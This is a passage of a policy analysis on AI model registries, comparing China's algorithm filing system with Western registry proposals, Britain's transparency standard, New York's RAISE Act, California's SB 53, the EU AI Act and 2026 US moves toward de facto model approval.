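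Sheehan gave no deadline, so the prediction may yet come true. But the three-year delay suggests that tools like the registry can operate for a long time without a comprehensive law. Reuse may even have contributed to the delay, because regulators have less need of such a law if they can control companion chatbots and phone assistants with a short clause or a notice. This is a guess, and a dispute within the government over the law's content would explain the delay equally well.

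### What made reuse possible, and what it cost

Anyone designing a disclosure rule can learn from the registry's broad trigger. The 2022 drafters tied the duty to file to a service's possible effect on the public and did not name a technology, so regulators could apply the rule to chatbots without amending it. But many companies can't easily tell whether they have to file, and cautious ones file anyway. The thousands of entities with a single entry include many small firms whose algorithms are unlikely to sway public opinion.

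The drafters also made filing a complete procedure, with deadlines and steps for changes and cancellation, so that later drafters could adopt all of it with one reference. Adopting it this way also carries over its omissions, which is partly why the CAC's testing of chatbots has such a weak legal basis.

The rules left much of the detail to the filing form, which the CAC could change without new legislation. This allowed it to move from a general self-assessment to seven templates. But companies can't tell from the rules what they will have to disclose. Liu, in a 2025 article on the legal disputes over filing, also criticises the unclear limits on what a filing must contain and the lack of a proper mechanism for making the information public. Public consultation softened the draft generative AI measures in 2023, but a new template requires no similar consultation.

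The filing number probably did the most to spread the system, because it let app stores and local governments act on a filing without understanding the algorithm behind it. It also let app stores make filing a condition of reaching users. Companies had 10 working days after launch to file, but they lose that time if an app store requires a number before it lists their app.

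## Whether Western model registries should copy it

A Western government could copy any of three parts of the Chinese system without the others: the list of algorithms or models, the power to approve a product before launch, and the practice of attaching later rules to one filing. Britain publishes a list of government algorithms without approving them, and in 2026 the US government held back certain AI models although it had no registry.

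Few people in the Western debate discuss China's registry directly. Sheehan does, but recommends only that other governments study the reuse of filings, not that they create a registry. The main proposals for a registry are *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) and *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). Both propose a list that can support later rules, and *AI Model Registries* explicitly leaves approval out of the registry.

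The critics fear that models will need government approval. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Loesel (2026) warns that any government checkpoint will expand. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict a model, but wants Congress to define and limit that power.

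### The proposals for a model registry

Carnegie published the proposal by Hadfield and colleagues in July 2023, the same month as Sheehan's paper on regulatory scaffolding. The proposal doesn't mention China's registry. It would require developers of large generative models to give a government office confidential descriptions of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but companies would keep the models and data themselves. The requirement would cover models with capabilities starting near or slightly above those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

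The registry that Hadfield and colleagues propose is milder than licensing because officials would not judge whether a model was safe. However, it would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, so a government could take a model off the market by de-registering it. De-registration is their minimum penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. They also describe registration as a foundation for licensing, if policymakers later want it.

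Hadfield and colleagues expect a registry to expose bad actors quickly, because anyone who evades such a light requirement would deserve a closer look. This seems optimistic, because a government has to find an unregistered model by some other means before it can notice the evasion.

The 2024 proposal is a much more detailed design. Hadfield is one of its authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so it is not independent support for the earlier one. A developer would register a model before deployment and report, among other things:

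- the number of parameters and the computing power used in training
- the amount, type and provenance of the training data
- a high-level description of the architecture
- the security standards that protect the model
- the methods and results of any evaluations the developer ran
- how the developer monitors the model after release

Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year and could group related models into families. Those that failed to comply would pay a percentage of their turnover. Businesses using a frontier model would have to check that its developer had registered it.

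McKernon and colleagues suggest a threshold just above the most capable models of 2024, using size, computing power and training data as proxies for capability. Companies would find these numbers much easier to apply than China's public-opinion test, but the numbers go out of date. That threshold would now cover many models that are nowhere near the frontier, while China's test has not needed a similar adjustment.

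McKernon and colleagues describe China's registry in one short paragraph, as an early attempt that collects too little information. They say its main purpose is to manage the effect of generative AI on public opinion, although the CAC opened it for recommendation algorithms months before ChatGPT existed. They argue that a registry would make later rules possible, such as licensing, incident reporting, outside evaluations, audits and mandatory off switches. The best evidence for this is that China had already attached two further sets of rules to its registry by the time they wrote, but they mention this only as an expansion and draw no conclusion from it.

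Their examples from other industries are more useful for thinking about approval. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, companies must register any substance they make or import in amounts over one tonne a year, and substances of high concern need authorisation. REACH therefore has both a register and an approval power, and companies can check in the law which substances each applies to.

### The objections and the replies

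Vague entries, such as Weibo's in China, are an obvious weakness. Pi and colleagues cite critics of Western registers who describe "transparency theater", in which organisations make a show of openness without letting anyone understand or challenge a decision. Entries with little detail can still be informative when there are many of them, as the researchers who mapped China's AI industry showed. McKernon and colleagues also ask for quantities, which are harder to keep vague than a description of how an algorithm works. Those quantities would help a government count and compare models, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous.

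Officials may also be unable to assess what they receive. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical expertise in government, lists mandatory registration among the policies that can backfire if governments design or carry them out badly. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines the feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Cuéllar also co-wrote this article, so at least one supporter of a registry takes the difficulty seriously. Supporters reply that officials will build expertise by running the system, but China's experience offers only uncertain evidence of this.

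Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the same research, warns that licensing could burden developers with few resources the most and leave the market to a handful of rich companies. It says many of these concerns also apply to registration. A high threshold for registration would avoid most of this problem, but one high enough to spare small companies may also miss a small company with a dangerous model. China has no such threshold, and its registry is full of small firms with a single entry.

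Of the critics, Loesel draws most on China, citing it as an example of a light filing duty that became licensing. That is broadly right, but it blurs the difference between the original algorithm filing and the CAC's second procedure, under which it tests models. This difference matters for anyone designing a registry. The existing registry made the approval step easier to add, but officials still had to decide to add it.

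The features that make a registry reusable also make it easy to tighten. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and say that governments should add rules only when evidence shows a need. They are surely sincere, but their list of possible additions includes licensing, and a later government would decide what counts as evidence.

Loesel also fears political control of speech. A government might first ask a company to show that its model won't help build cyberweapons, and a later one might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. This is a strong objection to approval, especially since Chinese officials do test what chatbots say about politics. The objection is much weaker against a list of model sizes and security measures, because officials would have no occasion to bargain over a model's answers. Vagle (2026), in *A First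 Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

Critics also argue that oversight would slow American companies and help China. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, replies that China's AI companies grew rapidly after China regulated AI. This shows that regulation need not stop an industry from growing, but it doesn't show whether Chinese companies would have grown faster without the approval step.

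Adding rules one at a time has drawn less criticism. *The Cafeteria Approach*, a post on the blog The Glittering Eye, objects that American courts would block this approach at every step and that Congress will probably get only one chance to legislate. This may be too pessimistic, since states can also legislate, but the difference is real. The CAC could extend a filing duty with one clause in a new regulation, which few American agencies can do.

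### The comparison with Britain

Pi and colleagues compared China's registry with Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. They read the rules, guidance and templates for both systems and analysed the public entries. The comparison covered each system's aims, legal basis and coverage, the information it requires, and how the authorities publish and maintain that information.

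They found that a register can play three roles. It can give an overall picture of who uses algorithms and for what, even if individual entries are poor. It can support oversight if registration is compulsory, somebody verifies the entries and there are consequences for not complying. It can also serve as infrastructure for later rules, an idea they borrow from Sheehan, who calls it scaffolding. These roles closely match the list, the power to approve and the practice of reuse.

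Pi and colleagues don't judge whether either register is effective, because the answer depends on what a government wants from it. A government can therefore learn from the study which design choices go with which functions, but not whether the Chinese system has prevented any harm.

The British standard began as a voluntary pilot in November 2021 and became mandatory for central government in February 2024. The number of published records rose from fewer than ten in 2022 to roughly eighty by 2025. Nobody outside the organisation checks a record, no statute imposes the requirement, and a department can use an unregistered tool without formal penalty. But each record is much more detailed than a public entry in China's registry, and anyone can search the records online. Amnesty International UK used them to investigate police use of algorithms.

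One police entry shows the limits of relying on outside readers. In 2022 the Hampshire and Thames Valley forces published an entry for DARAT, a tool to help officers grade the risk of future domestic abuse. The forces listed the data sources and 46 risk factors, and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 they had not updated the entry, even to add the assessment. They had put the tool on hold, but Pi and colleagues could learn this only from other sources.

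In 2022, a House of Lords committee recommended regular reviews of entries and some penalty for missing or incomplete ones. The DARAT case supports the committee, but penalties alone may not be enough, since Chinese developers often fail to refile updated models despite a legal duty to do so. Chinese companies also answer to a regulator, whereas British departments report on themselves, which could explain much of the difference in compliance between the two countries.

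### What Western law requires

New York comes closest to the model registry proposals, although it registers companies rather than individual models. Under its RAISE Act, large frontier developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. The state opened its portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Frontier models are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

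Large developers must also publish a safety framework. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish transparency reports on its models and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. New York exempts the incident reports from its public records law, so here too the regulator learns more than the public. A new unit in the attorney general's office will enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

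New York could become a Western example of reuse. Governor Kathy Hochul said in September that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). If it did, it would already know which companies to contact. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes a different kind of reuse, in which states would exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. Both ideas are still suggestions.

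California's SB 53 uses the same revenue threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but sets up no registry. Developers must report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, and employees who report certain risks are protected. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opposition to the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. California therefore gets some of the information a registry would collect, but officials have to look for it in documents that each company writes in its own way.

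The EU's AI Act provides for a database of AI systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as in education, law enforcement or migration, rather than the size of their model. McKernon and colleagues describe the database as mainly a directory of contacts, since other parts of the Act contain the safety requirements. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so it's too early to judge from the database how well a European list of private systems works. The EU also has less need for a reusable filing than China, because it put its rules into one law from the start.

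### Whether drift towards approval needs a registry

The United States moved towards model approval in 2026 without a registry. President Biden's 2023 order had required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it on returning to office. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order for a voluntary review programme. Lawfare reported that month that critics of the draft had worried such a review could become licensing. Under the signed text, nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

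Ten days later, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. In early July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one created it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the other side of politics, likewise calls the programme de facto preapproval.

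The administration reportedly finished its framework for the programme in August but did not publish it, whereas Chinese companies can read the standard their models have to meet. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. The group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce a request for information about the framework, according to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

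These events also weaken the alternative Loesel proposed in May, which was for companies to keep submitting models voluntarily to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Department of Commerce. By the end of June it was clear that a voluntary programme offers little protection if the government can block a model by other means. Officials need a reason to hold back a product and a way to do it. China's regulators had takedown orders and the cooperation of app stores, and the American government had export controls.

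The American case shows that this kind of drift can happen without a registry, but a registry could make it easier. If a company must file before launch and nobody may use an unregistered model, an official can block a release just by not processing the filing. The 2023 proposal has both features, and the 2024 one comes close by making business customers check for registration. New York's system gives officials less leverage, because a company registers once and doesn't have to file each model for acceptance before release.

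Careful wording does little to restrain officials. Neither China's filing rules nor the American order provides for licensing, yet officials in both countries went further than the text. Conner wants mandatory disclosure of any restriction on a model, court review and perhaps a congressional override. These would help most if companies were willing to sue. Anthropic is fighting the government in court over a separate measure, its designation as a "supply chain risk", but OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 and worked with officials to get them lifted.

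Some critics of the American system would accept an approval requirement with clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the current system "the worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and acts after release, but agrees with Anthropic that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the June order contains the basis for a workable system and should have been mandatory. A legislature that wants officials to have approval power would do better to write that power into law, with criteria and a right of appeal, than to create a registry and let officials turn it into an approval system.
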